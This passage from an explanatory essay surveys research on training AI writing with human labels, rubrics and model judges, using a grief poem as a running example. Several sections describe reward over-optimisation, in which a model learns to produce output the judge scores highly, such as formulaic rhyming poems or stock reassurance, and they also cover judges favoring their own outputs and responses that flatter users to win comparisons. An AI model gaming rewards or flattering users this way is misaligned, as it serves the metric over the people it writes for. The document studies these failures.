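An experiment with short stories is closer to the case of poetry. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write 1,000-word stories. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised the stories' average score by 39 points out of 100. Training with Qwen3-8B as its own judge recovered only 8% of that gain before the expert's scores began to fall. After the researchers trained the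 judge on the expert's written feedback, using it recovered 80% to 100% of the gain.

The expert wrote no stories for Qwen3-8B to imitate, so the small model reached the higher scores from its own drafts. This fits the second view, although the gain alone doesn't show whether the model occasionally wrote such stories before this training. But the judgment needed to bring out the better stories had to come from outside the small model, which fits the first view. Since the expert was a model, the experiment can't show that human readers would have liked the stories more.

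### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The most direct test of the second view is to give the base model many attempts and see whether it can do everything the trained model can. Researchers have mostly done this in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and supply the reward, called a *verifiable reward*.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

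1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will almost certainly fail on a single attempt but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 10% of attempts and another on 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average success on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But within 256 attempts, the base model has a more than 99% chance of solving both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first.

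Yue and colleagues found much the same pattern across several model families and types of task. These are their results for the base model Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

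Training nearly tripled success on a single attempt while slightly reducing the range of problems the model could solve at all. On an easier set of problems, success within 256 attempts hardly changed. On a 2024 mathematics competition with 30 problems, the trained model solved 19, all among the 23 that the base model solved.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the base model's results, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. In a set of school mathematics problems, 24 of 25 had at least one sound solution. The pattern was similar in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because the code must pass every test. In a sample of the programming results, though, the trained model solved one problem that its starting model did not, which could easily be chance.

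*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this kind of training has trouble teaching a model new abilities. A common algorithm samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer is wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight attempts per problem and a success rate of one in 1,000, over 99% of groups contain no correct answer.

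*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a controlled test of the same limit. Researchers taught some models to reason only forward, others only backward, and others in both ways. The models with both strategies at first chose between them at random, and reinforcement learning taught them to choose better. The models with only one strategy learned to apply it to longer problems, but they leveled off at about 60% for forward reasoning and 50% for backward reasoning because training had no better strategy to select.

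### Longer training and outside help

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that they stopped training too soon. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports a finding that trained models can produce solutions absent from the base model. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model given much more training would eventually overtake the base model.

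The 2,000 extra steps in the experiment by Du and colleagues produced a real gain in reasoning, but the original model may already have been able to find the same solutions. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they gave the base model repeated attempts at 29 problems that it had gotten wrong and the trained model had gotten right. The base model solved 60% of them within four attempts and all 29 within 64.

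Evidence of new abilities is clearer when a model trains on solutions it did not write. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues chose 20 problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base model, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions could solve more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

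These results suggest that examples can add abilities that rewards alone do not. This claim is narrower than the claim that everything after pre-training is superficial, and the evidence for it is better. But the studies used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial models after far longer training.

### What would count against the view

All these experiments on reasoning used verifiable rewards, so they bear on human preferences only by analogy, and the analogy fails when all of a model's outputs are poor. Raters can still rank eight weak poems from worst to best, which gives the model something to learn from, whereas eight wrong answers all earn the same reward and give it nothing. If developers repeat the ranking and training many times, each round could make slightly better poems common enough for raters to see and reward in the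 next. The model might eventually write poems that its base model practically never wrote. Preference training might therefore add more than the experiments on reasoning suggest, unless over-optimisation spoils the poems first.

The clearest usable evidence against the second view would be a model that, after training on labels, does something its base model fails to do even with a good prompt and a fixed number of attempts, as large as is practical. The test needs a fixed number because nobody could show that the base model would never succeed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts.

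Even then, repeated failure doesn't prove that a base model lacks an ability. If the model fails 3,000 times in a row, its true success rate is probably below one in 1,000, but it could still be one in 10,000. As the 22,000-fold factor shows, training could make even such rare successes common. Rates this low are easier to rule out in mathematics, where a program can check millions of answers, than in poetry, where a person needs days to read even a few thousand poems.

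### Finding the widower poem

For poetry, the second view predicts that labels will make a model's typical poem more like the best drafts its base model can produce. A developer could estimate the result before collecting labels by sampling 1,000 poems about grief from the base model and having a careful reader pick out the best. If the widower's tea is among them, a modest number of labels should be enough to make such poems common, and more labels should bring little further improvement.

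If many thousands of drafts include nothing like the better poem, then on the second view the developer should start from a better base model or have poets write examples for the model to imitate, rather than hire better raters as the first view suggests. The raters could be fairly ordinary readers, provided they didn't all make the same mistakes. If they all had a weakness for neat rhymes, the model would probably learn it from them, even if it could already write the better poem.

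## Third view: models can supply most of the judgments

Ordinary preference training already uses a reward model for most of the scoring. On the third view, developers can use a model for most of the comparisons too. People write a standard, a model judge applies it to as many drafts as training requires, and human labels provide starting data and a check on the model's judgments.

If a model can learn to write from pre-training text, as the second view holds, it can presumably learn to criticize from the same text, which includes reviews, workshop comments and marked essays. Model judges should also improve as models do, while human raters stay about the same. Model judges are also cheaper. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run in which one of Google's cheaper models scored about 12,800 outputs, each against about seven criteria, for about $12. At a minute per output, one person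 would have needed more than 200 hours.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels of harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, using human labels, so it would help with almost anything. They gave it 182,831 requests meant to draw out harmful answers, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model.

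When a user wanted to get into a neighbor's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to criticize its answer using a principle drawn at random from a written set of 16. The model wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers next told it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against hacking. After four rounds of this for each request, they fine-tuned a base model on the revised answers and on ordinary helpful ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. Large models did almost as well without the critique.

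In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request. A separate model, usually a plain base model, received both answers with a principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", and completed the phrase "The answer is" with A or B. This produced 182,831 preference pairs about harm. The researchers added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so the model judge supplied about 57% of the combined pairs. They trained a reward model on this mixture and used it for reinforcement learning in the usual way.

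The researchers recorded the probability that the judge gave to each letter, so a 73% probability for A counts like 73 of 100 readers choosing A. Recording only the preferred letter gave much worse results. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, it was nearly always almost certain of its choice, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A probability of 60% corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.4 between the two outputs. Without the limit, the trained model learned to give more extreme answers.

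Crowdworkers then compared the resulting models in conversation and found those trained on the judge's verdicts significantly less harmful than those trained on human labels of harm. But the two kinds of training had followed different standards. The earlier raters had picked the less harmful answer, which often rewarded a refusal to engage, while the crowdworkers in the new test were told to prefer an answer that explained its objections. So the result is weak evidence that a model judges harm better than people do, and stronger evidence that developers can revise a written standard more easily than a large set of old labels.

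Too much training against the reward model made the answers harsh, or filled them with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues noticed this by reading the outputs and rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

### Rubrics as rewards

Bai and colleagues used the same principles for every request. A *rubric* is a more detailed list of criteria, which developers often write for a single request. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), at the data company Scale AI, turned such lists directly into rewards for reinforcement learning.

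Experts can write the criteria, as six specialists in travel planning and academic writing did for *ARISE-RL* (2026). Each criterion had to be a single claim that a judge could check separately. More often, a model writes the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues gave a model each question and a reference answer, and had it write 7 to 20 criteria per question. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a model compares a stronger answer with a weaker one and turns the differences into criteria. People can also revise a model's draft. *RUBAS* (2026), which concerns the safety of AI agents, found that rubrics revised by people and rubrics written by models gave broadly similar scores, though the revised ones were generally stricter.

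In the simplest version, the judge gives a yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the output meets:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They also gave a weight of 0.9 to avoiding each of several common mistakes. A verifiable reward is the special case of this approach with one criterion that a program can check. Other schemes use scores instead of yes-or-no judgments. In *Writer-R1* (2026), which trains models on open-ended writing, the judge gives each criterion a whole-number score and a comment.

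Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than fixed weights, but it makes the reward harder to explain because nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria.

### A rubric for the grief poem

Suppose a developer writes four criteria for the poem about grief. The table applies them to an unrhymed version of the widower poem, the ocean poem, and a dull third poem that lists the contents of a dead man's desk in neat couplets.

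| Criterion | Weight | Widower | Ocean | Desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is about a loss | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It includes an object or habit of one particular person | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| It avoids saying that time heals | 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| It rhymes | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.91** | **0.41** | **1.00** |
| **Reward with "It is moving" added at weight 1.0, if the judge answers correctly** | | **0.93** | **0.31** | **0.76** |

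The widower poem scores well above the ocean poem on the four criteria. A judge can check each criterion by pointing to something in the text, such as the tea or the line about time. But the desk poem gets the highest reward. With enough training on this reward, a language model would learn to write poems like it, because they are easier to write than good ones.

Adding the criterion "It is moving" ranks the widower poem first again, but only if the judge can already tell which poem is moving, which is what the rubric was supposed to help it decide. "The image is fresh" has the same problem unless the developer lists the stale images. A judge can easily check whether a poem mentions seas, storms or winter, but banning them works only until the model settles on another cliché.

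The usual advice for writing rubrics doesn't solve this. *QUBRIC*'s instructions forbid abstract criteria that depend on the judge's own knowledge. That suits medicine, where one rubric from Gunjal and colleagues requires the answer to recommend about 150 units of bicarbonate over the first four hours. An equally literal criterion based on the widower poem would require tea, and the model would learn to put tea in every poem. *QUBRIC*'s instructions also treat content that both answers share as probably essential, so a model following them to compare two poems about the ocean might require every answer to mention the ocean.

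### What rubric training has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues tested their method on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians had written the grading criteria. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards and tested it on 1,000 conversations they had held back:

| How the judge scored answers during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A mark from 1 to 10, with no criteria | 23.9% |
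| A mark from 1 to 10, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model's criteria did about as well as the physicians', which is good evidence for the third view. But they depended on a reference answer, and without one the score fell by almost four points. In the main experiments, the same small OpenAI model was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. However, a science model trained with rubrics also did better on multiple-choice questions, whose correct answers don't depend on a judge. The relative gain over training on plain marks was 7% on those questions, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

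A fixed list of general criteria, such as concision and correct information, did worse when applied to every request than criteria written for each question. A fixed rubric for poetry, with entries such as "vivid imagery", would probably have the same weakness.

The training run in *Autorubric* used criteria curated by experts and produced a more modest gain. The average score on 81 requests kept out of training rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Even this overstates the improvement, because 0.795 is the score of the best of ten checkpoints, chosen on those same 81 requests. The score on the training requests had started to fall by the fourth pass through the data.

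### How Kimi K2 learned from its own verdicts

AI labs now also use rubrics for creative work. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on several large models, including GLM-5, whose criteria for chat and role-play cover expressiveness and creativity. It also notes that developers often document these practices only in part.

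The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives one of the fuller accounts of this approach. For creative writing and other tasks without checkable answers, Kimi K2 wrote several responses and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. It had first learned to judge from public and in-house preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, the developers kept updating the judge with results from tasks that a program could check. They argue that this grounds its more subjective judgments in verifiable results, although it isn't obvious why learning to check mathematics would make it better at judging poems.

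The judge worked from three sets of rubrics. The core set covered clarity and relevance, fluent conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. The second set forbade two tricks for winning comparisons: opening with praise for the user and explaining why the response is good. Moonshot's staff wrote the third set for particular kinds of instruction. The judge could also weigh most criteria against its own prior preferences.

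The first two sets don't cover imagery, rhythm or surprise. Unless the third set does, which the report doesn't specify, the judge's standard for a good poem must come mainly from its earlier training. The report also acknowledges that the rubrics may favor confident answers where doubt would be more appropriate, and a preference for single, clear answers could do some harm in poetry.

Kimi K2 won 85.0% of the creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark, but a model judged those too. In July 2025, it ranked fifth overall on a public leaderboard based on more than 3,000 blind votes by users. Those votes covered all kinds of requests, so they are weak evidence of how good its poems are.

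### What people still supply

How much human work remains in these schemes depends on what one counts. Constitutional AI replaced the labels about harm with 16 principles and some worked examples. But the model that wrote the first answers had learned to be helpful from human labels, and the final reward model also learned from more than 135,000 human comparisons. Kimi K2's judge first learned from preference datasets, so any human judgments in them still influence how it ranks poems that no person has read.

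People also notice new faults. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the criteria about common mistakes made no difference to the HealthBench score. They suggest that a model has trouble anticipating which mistakes matter, which often takes human intuition and expertise. Similarly, someone had to notice the stock reassurance in Anthropic's outputs before anyone could write a principle against it.

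Finally, someone has to show that the model's judgments are right. Bai and colleagues collected more than 18,000 human comparisons to test their models. Gunjal and colleagues could say that a model's criteria matched the physicians' only because physicians had written tens of thousands of criteria for HealthBench. A similar test for poems about grief would need a large collection of pairs judged by careful readers, and building one would take much of the human effort that model judgments are meant to save.

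### Do judges favor their own writing?

The main objection is that a judge passes on its own errors and favors text like its own. Rubrics ought to help, since a yes or no on a narrow criterion leaves less room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They took criteria that a program could check, such as a ban on commas, and looked at outputs that failed them. For each judge, they calculated

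self-preference ratio = (how often it wrongly passes its own failures) / (how often it wrongly passes unrelated models' failures)

A judge that wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5, and a ratio of 1 means no bias. On simple instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those results were statistically reliable. The bias was clearer on programming tests. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 even though 97% of its verdicts were correct, so high accuracy doesn't rule out a strong bias in the remaining errors. Differences in the difficulty of the outputs explained only part of the bias.

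The researchers then turned to HealthBench, where many criteria are matters of opinion, and compared each judge with the majority vote of five large models. GPT-5 raised its own score by more than 4 points out of 100, and a small Gemma model raised its own by almost 11. Two Llama models showed no such bias. Criteria that concern communication or describe a fault were especially prone to it, and a rubric for poems would need many of both.

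Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that much of the reported bias toward a judge's own answers reflects uncertainty. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer only because it can't tell which answer is right. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and repeated the comparison. In reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. But in one family of models, the bias that remained on general requests grew with size, from about zero in models with up to 3 billion parameters to 12 percentage points at 32 billion. Their correction also casts less doubt on the study by Pombal and colleagues, whose ratio already compares how a judge treats its own failures with how it treats other models' failures.

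The distinction matters for training, which can average out uncertain guesses but not a consistent bias.

When a model ranks only its own drafts, as Kimi K2 did, a general preference for its own work can't change the order. But it may still prefer the more predictable draft. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models rated predictable text higher than people did, whether or not the models had written it. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was less closely connected to predictability than to a judge's ability to recognize its own outputs, so the cause is still in dispute. If Wataoka and colleagues are right, poetry is about the worst case, because the judge would tend to favor the predictable image of the ocean over the surprising one of the widower's tea.

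### Several judges and human checks

One remedy is to use several judges. If five judges each judge about 70% of pairs correctly, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70% when they all make the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests using one family of models only for judging, but warns that the bias may remain because different models train on much of the same text.

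Pombal and colleagues also reduced the bias by dropping criteria on which the judges often disagreed. For poems, this might remove the criteria that matter most and leave only those that are easy to check, because judges will agree about whether a poem rhymes but disagree about whether the rest of the poem justifies its ending.

Human checks are the better safeguard, because people can catch mistakes that all the judges share. *R2-Write* (2026) reports 89.3% alignment between its judges and human judgment on creative writing, based on 50 cases. But a check made before training is weak evidence of how reliably a judge will rate the poems the model writes later, since training steers the model toward whatever the judge overrates. If the desk poem never appeared among the early drafts, no early check could have shown that the judge overrates it. Developers would have to keep sampling recent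 drafts, especially those with the highest rewards, and show them to readers who don't know the scores.

### Training a poet with a model judge

If the third view is right, a few good readers could replace a large group of raters. They would write principles and examples for a model that judges poems, judge perhaps several hundred pairs themselves to test it, and occasionally read the newest drafts. Readers who don't know which model wrote each poem should like the resulting poems about as much as those from a model trained on tens of thousands of human labels.

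A developer could test this by training two copies of the same model, one on readers' verdicts and one on the judge's, and having new readers compare their poems at several points during training. If the judge rewards familiarity, the copy trained on its verdicts may do well at first, as it drops bad rhymes and greeting-card endings, and then fall behind the other copy while its reward continues to rise. The pairs used to test the judge should therefore include strange poems that good readers love, because a judge can score well on ordinary pairs and still prefer the ocean to something like the widower's tea.

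## Can raters tell a good poem from a bad one?

Under the first view, a model's poems improve only if raters prefer the better poem. The third view also requires a model judge that can reproduce those preferences. Studies of poems and stories give reason to doubt both conditions. Untrained readers often favor poems that an editor would reject, and reward models that catch mistakes well often choose poorly between two competent pieces of writing.

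### Liking, craft and emotional effect

A rater who picks the better of two poems may be judging by how much they like each poem, how well made it is by the standards of people who know poetry, or how strongly it affects them. These criteria can conflict. A recent widow might find the tea poem almost unbearable and choose the ocean poem because it comforts her. An editor might admire the tea poem's restraint and feel nothing. The label doesn't record which criterion the rater used.

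Questionnaires can confuse a poem's quality with how it makes readers feel. Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2015), in *Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation*, used a scale that combined "I like this poem" with "This poem makes me unhappy". Agreeing with the second statement lowered the poem's score, so a poem about grief loses points if it succeeds in making readers sad. They acknowledge that it isn't clear how readers should rate a poem they appreciate but find very sad.

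To measure craft, psychologists often ask experts for an overall rating without telling them what to look for, a method known as the Consensual Assessment Technique. According to Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, panels average about ten judges and often reach a reliability of 0.7 to 0.9. Reliability here is roughly the correlation one would expect between the panel's average ratings and those of a second panel like it. It is much higher than the agreement between individual experts:

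panel reliability = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' ratings. With ten judges, a panel reliability of 0.7 to 0.9 requires an r of only 0.19 to 0.47. Ten experts together can give a dependable verdict on a poem, but one expert's rating is a rough guide to what another would say. A preference pair labeled by a single expert is therefore less dependable than the published figures suggest.

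Experts also agree more about some poems than others. In *Evaluating digital poetry*, Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2016) had graduate students in experimental digital media rate recent digital poems. The students agreed well about the best and worst poems but not about the rest. This is a problem for preference training, because a model's drafts for the same request are often close in quality.

### Untrained readers and magazine poems

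In their 2015 study, Lamb and colleagues collected 90 short contemporary poems, all written by people. Thirty came from *Poetry*, one of the most prestigious magazines in the field, and 30 from lesser-known online magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem. The last 30 came from the beginners' section of an online forum, and no moderator had praised them. Crowdworkers in the United States rated the poems on one of four questionnaires, and each poem received 20 ratings on each questionnaire. Scores could range from −4 to +4.

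| What readers rated | *Poetry* | Lesser-known magazines | Beginners' forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.78 | 1.14 | 1.54 |
| Willingness to spend effort on the poem | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.46 |
| The author's skill | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| Quality | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.40 |
| Novelty | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

Readers liked the beginners' poems best and thought their writers were the most skilled. Carelessness can't explain this, since careless readers would have given the three groups similar scores. Adding test questions and bonuses to make people pay attention didn't change the pattern.

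Novelty was the exception, because readers noticed that the magazine poems were less like other poems they had read. But they didn't rate those poems higher for it.

The wording of a questionnaire may affect the ratings. Two of the four questionnaires had the same pair of questions about quality. The first also had questions about whether the text was a poem and whether it resembled other poems, while the second had questions about whether it was unlike other poems and whether it was clichéd. The beginners' lead over *Poetry* was 1.17 points on the first and only 0.55 on the second, where the differences between groups were not statistically reliable. This could be chance, but if asking about clichés makes readers take them into account, developers could get better labels by adding a question.

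Lamb and colleagues suspected that the magazine poems were too difficult for untrained readers, so they repeated the experiment with poems written for children. This time readers didn't prefer the worse poems, so difficulty probably explains much of the original reversal. But readers still weren't good judges. They gave the better group higher averages on eight of nine measures, though none of the differences was statistically reliable.

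The study treats the editors' choices as the correct answer, though Lamb and colleagues concede that editors have their own tastes and biases. Someone who finds *Poetry* needlessly obscure could say that the crowdworkers were right. Either way, the two groups applied different standards, and a developer who collects labels has to choose between them.

### Readers and ChatGPT's poems

Porter and Machery (2024) found a similar preference in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They chose five poems by each of ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky. They had ChatGPT 3.5 write poems in each poet's style and kept the first five, without selecting the best. In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems and guessed which ones a person had written. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly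 worse than chance, because they were more likely to think a person had written the model's poems than the poets' own.

In the second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems, five by poets and five by the model, for 14 qualities on a seven-point scale. The model's poems scored about one point higher for overall quality, and each of them scored higher than all five human poems. Their largest lead was for rhythm, and readers also found them more moving. Originality was the only quality with no reliable difference. Telling readers that a model had written the poems lowered their ratings of overall quality by about 0.8 points, so for a fair comparison, readers shouldn't know who wrote each poem.

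Porter and Machery suggest that the model's poems express emotions and themes more directly, which makes them easier for non-experts to understand. Readers may have mistaken the complexity of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. Over 90% of the participants in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year or less. The model's poems were also more likely to rhyme throughout (89%, compared with 40% of the human poems). Chaucer's English is more than 600 years old, which probably made his poems harder to read. The experiment therefore compared easy poems with difficult ones as much as it compared a model with poets, and the quality ratings are based on only ten poems.

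It also shows how hard it is to collect separate labels for liking, craft and emotional effect. Ratings of the 14 qualities rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.77, so these readers were largely making the same judgment when they called a poem moving, beautiful or profound. Originality ratings followed a slightly different pattern, as novelty ratings had in the study by Lamb and colleagues.

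In the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?*, the poet Lisa Russ Spaar argues that AI usually can't surprise readers as a human poet can, because it produces its responses in a logical order. She also says that people who read silently may not notice that a model's poem lacks music. Yet untrained readers rated the model's poems furthest ahead on rhythm. They may have been responding to regular meter and rhyme, while Spaar was listening for something less predictable. If so, a reward model trained on these readers' ratings would learn to favor regular meter and rhyme.

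### Readers with more training

Readers with some literary education don't always do better. In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) spent seven months teaching GPT-4 to write poems in Hebrew, without retraining it. In each session, they introduced a principle of poetry, had the model write drafts, criticized them and asked for revisions. The model then summarized the lesson for later sessions. It learned to write coherent free verse but never produced consistent rhyme and meter.

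They then tested 50 readers (32 humanities students and 18 humanities graduates). Each judged three poems by the model and three by established poets. The readers attributed 54% of the poets' poems and 52% of the model's poems to a person. Individual readers' results also varied about as much as they would from guessing, so the average probably doesn't hide a group who could reliably tell the difference. The experiment used recorded readings, so silent reading is less likely to explain the result.

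A tie of this kind is weak evidence of equal quality. Readers guessed who had written each poem, not which poem was better, and Tohar and colleagues state that the test doesn't establish equal literary value. The test was also fairly small. Average accuracy was 51%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 57%, so readers might have had a modest ability to identify the writer that the study couldn't detect. The researchers had also chosen 20 of the model's 30 poems, partly to avoid near-duplicates, before losing two to recording problems. Readers therefore didn't see how repetitive the full set was.

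Specialists reading English poems did much better. For *POEMetric*, Li and colleagues recruited experts, including professional poets and literature professors, who rated poems without knowing who had written them. The experts rated how far they agreed that a person had written each poem on a five-point scale. The human poems averaged 4.23, and no model averaged more than 2.88. For overall quality, the human poems averaged 3.46 and the best model's poems averaged 2.40. The experts recognized only one of the 13 human poems as a famous work, so reputation can't explain much of the gap.

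The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. The experts had more training than the students, and they were reading poems in fixed forms such as the sonnet, where a model may have to write awkward sentences to fit the rhyme. The models in *POEMetric* also wrote each poem from a single prompt, whereas GPT-4 had received months of criticism from a literary scholar and her colleagues. If the criticism made the difference, the Hebrew study is good evidence that expert feedback helps, even though its readers couldn't tell the poems apart.

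### Learning from Reddit votes

Even when readers' verdicts follow some standard, a reward model still has to learn it. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could, using stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction from prompts and readers vote for the stories they like. They paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as preferred.

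Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the winner had been posted later. Longer stories had also won 65% of the pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until shorter and longer stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

The best reward model trained on these pairs predicted the more popular story 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the model judges with no special training, was right 73% of the time, and the small open models were right 56% to 60% of the time. Selecting pairs carefully mattered more than having more of them. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting dates leveled off at 65%. Trained on about a million pairs without the correction for length, it leveled off at 70% and usually picked the longer story.

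So a reward model can learn a good deal about what a group of readers likes. These readers had fairly specific tastes. The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline, while many losing stories felt dry. A model trained on such votes might well end the widower poem with a twist, such as revealing that the wife is alive and has left him, which could win votes on the forum but ruin the poem.

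A further test was less encouraging. For each of 40 prompts, two OpenAI models wrote 64 stories, which the reward model scored. When 46 crowdworkers compared the highest-scoring story with the lowest-scoring one, they preferred the higher-scoring one only 56.4% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.26 in the Bradley–Terry formula. Fein and colleagues reported in the paper's 2025 preprint that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this test. Some of the shortfall may come from disagreement among readers, which limits how reliably any judge can predict individual choices. But preference training pushes a model toward whatever gets the highest reward, and here the highest-scoring stories were only slightly more popular than the lowest-scoring ones.

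The skill also transferred poorly to other kinds of labels. Fein and colleagues tested their best reward model on five public sets of writing comparisons assembled by Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), which consist largely of model-written drafts and edited versions, many of them labeled by experts. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of the sets and 67% on the fifth. Both the raters and the texts differed from those in the model's training data, so the low scores don't establish a conflict between popular and expert taste. A reward model trained on complete stories by people may be bad at comparing two versions of a model's draft.

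### When both texts are competent

In ordinary preference data, one answer often contains a factual error or ignores part of the request, and a reward model can do well by detecting such faults. Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to remove these faults from the comparison. They had 20 language models respond to creative writing requests and discarded texts that contained serious errors of grammar or fact or did not follow the instructions. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant good enough to publish and 2 meant competent but predictable. A pair was eligible only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point. The benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

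The researchers tested 21 models:

| Type of model | Number tested | Accuracy across all genres | Accuracy on English poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that return only a number | 4 | 52.7% on average | 36% to 72% |
| Model judges without special training | 14 | 53.9% on average | 50% to 80% |
| Reward models that reason in writing first | 3 | 50.3% to 81.8%, depending on model and language | 52% to 92% |

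Ying and colleagues compare the 52.7% with the 95% that reward models reach on RewardBench, a test that emphasizes safety, factual accuracy and following instructions. They describe this as a drop of 42 percentage points once the objective clues are gone. But the two benchmarks use different texts, so the drop could also reflect differences in genre, raters or the difficulty of the pairs. The comparison is good evidence that a high score on an ordinary test is a poor guide to a reward model's taste, but it doesn't measure how much of the usual accuracy comes from catching errors.

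Some models have real ability that the averages obscure. In English, one ordinary reward model was right 62.6% of the time and one judge 68.7%, which guessing would almost never produce on 1,200 pairs. The published results also probably contain a mistake, because two unrelated reward models have the same English scores in seven of the eight genres. Leaving out one of them would raise the average only to about 53.5%.

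The researchers also did not fully remove length as a clue. The lengths of the preferred English texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones. If the texts in each pair had been close in length, the two groups would have varied by similar amounts. A model could therefore have done somewhat better by favoring unusually long or short texts.

The best result, 81.8%, came from one model with 7 billion parameters, tested in English. It writes out its reasoning before choosing, and Ying and colleagues suggest that judging style requires this step. But two related models that also reason first scored only 56.8% and 62.5% in English. In *LitBench*, training a reward model to explain its choice lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. Something other than reasoning must therefore explain most of the best model's success.

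The 14 judges averaged about 65% on English poems, compared with about 55% on all English texts. But almost every English poetry score is a multiple of 4%, which implies that there were only about 25 pairs of poems. With so few pairs, a judge could plausibly score anywhere from 32% to 68% by guessing. The best reward model scored 92%, which is well outside that range but still represents only about 23 correct choices.

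### Model judges and human poems

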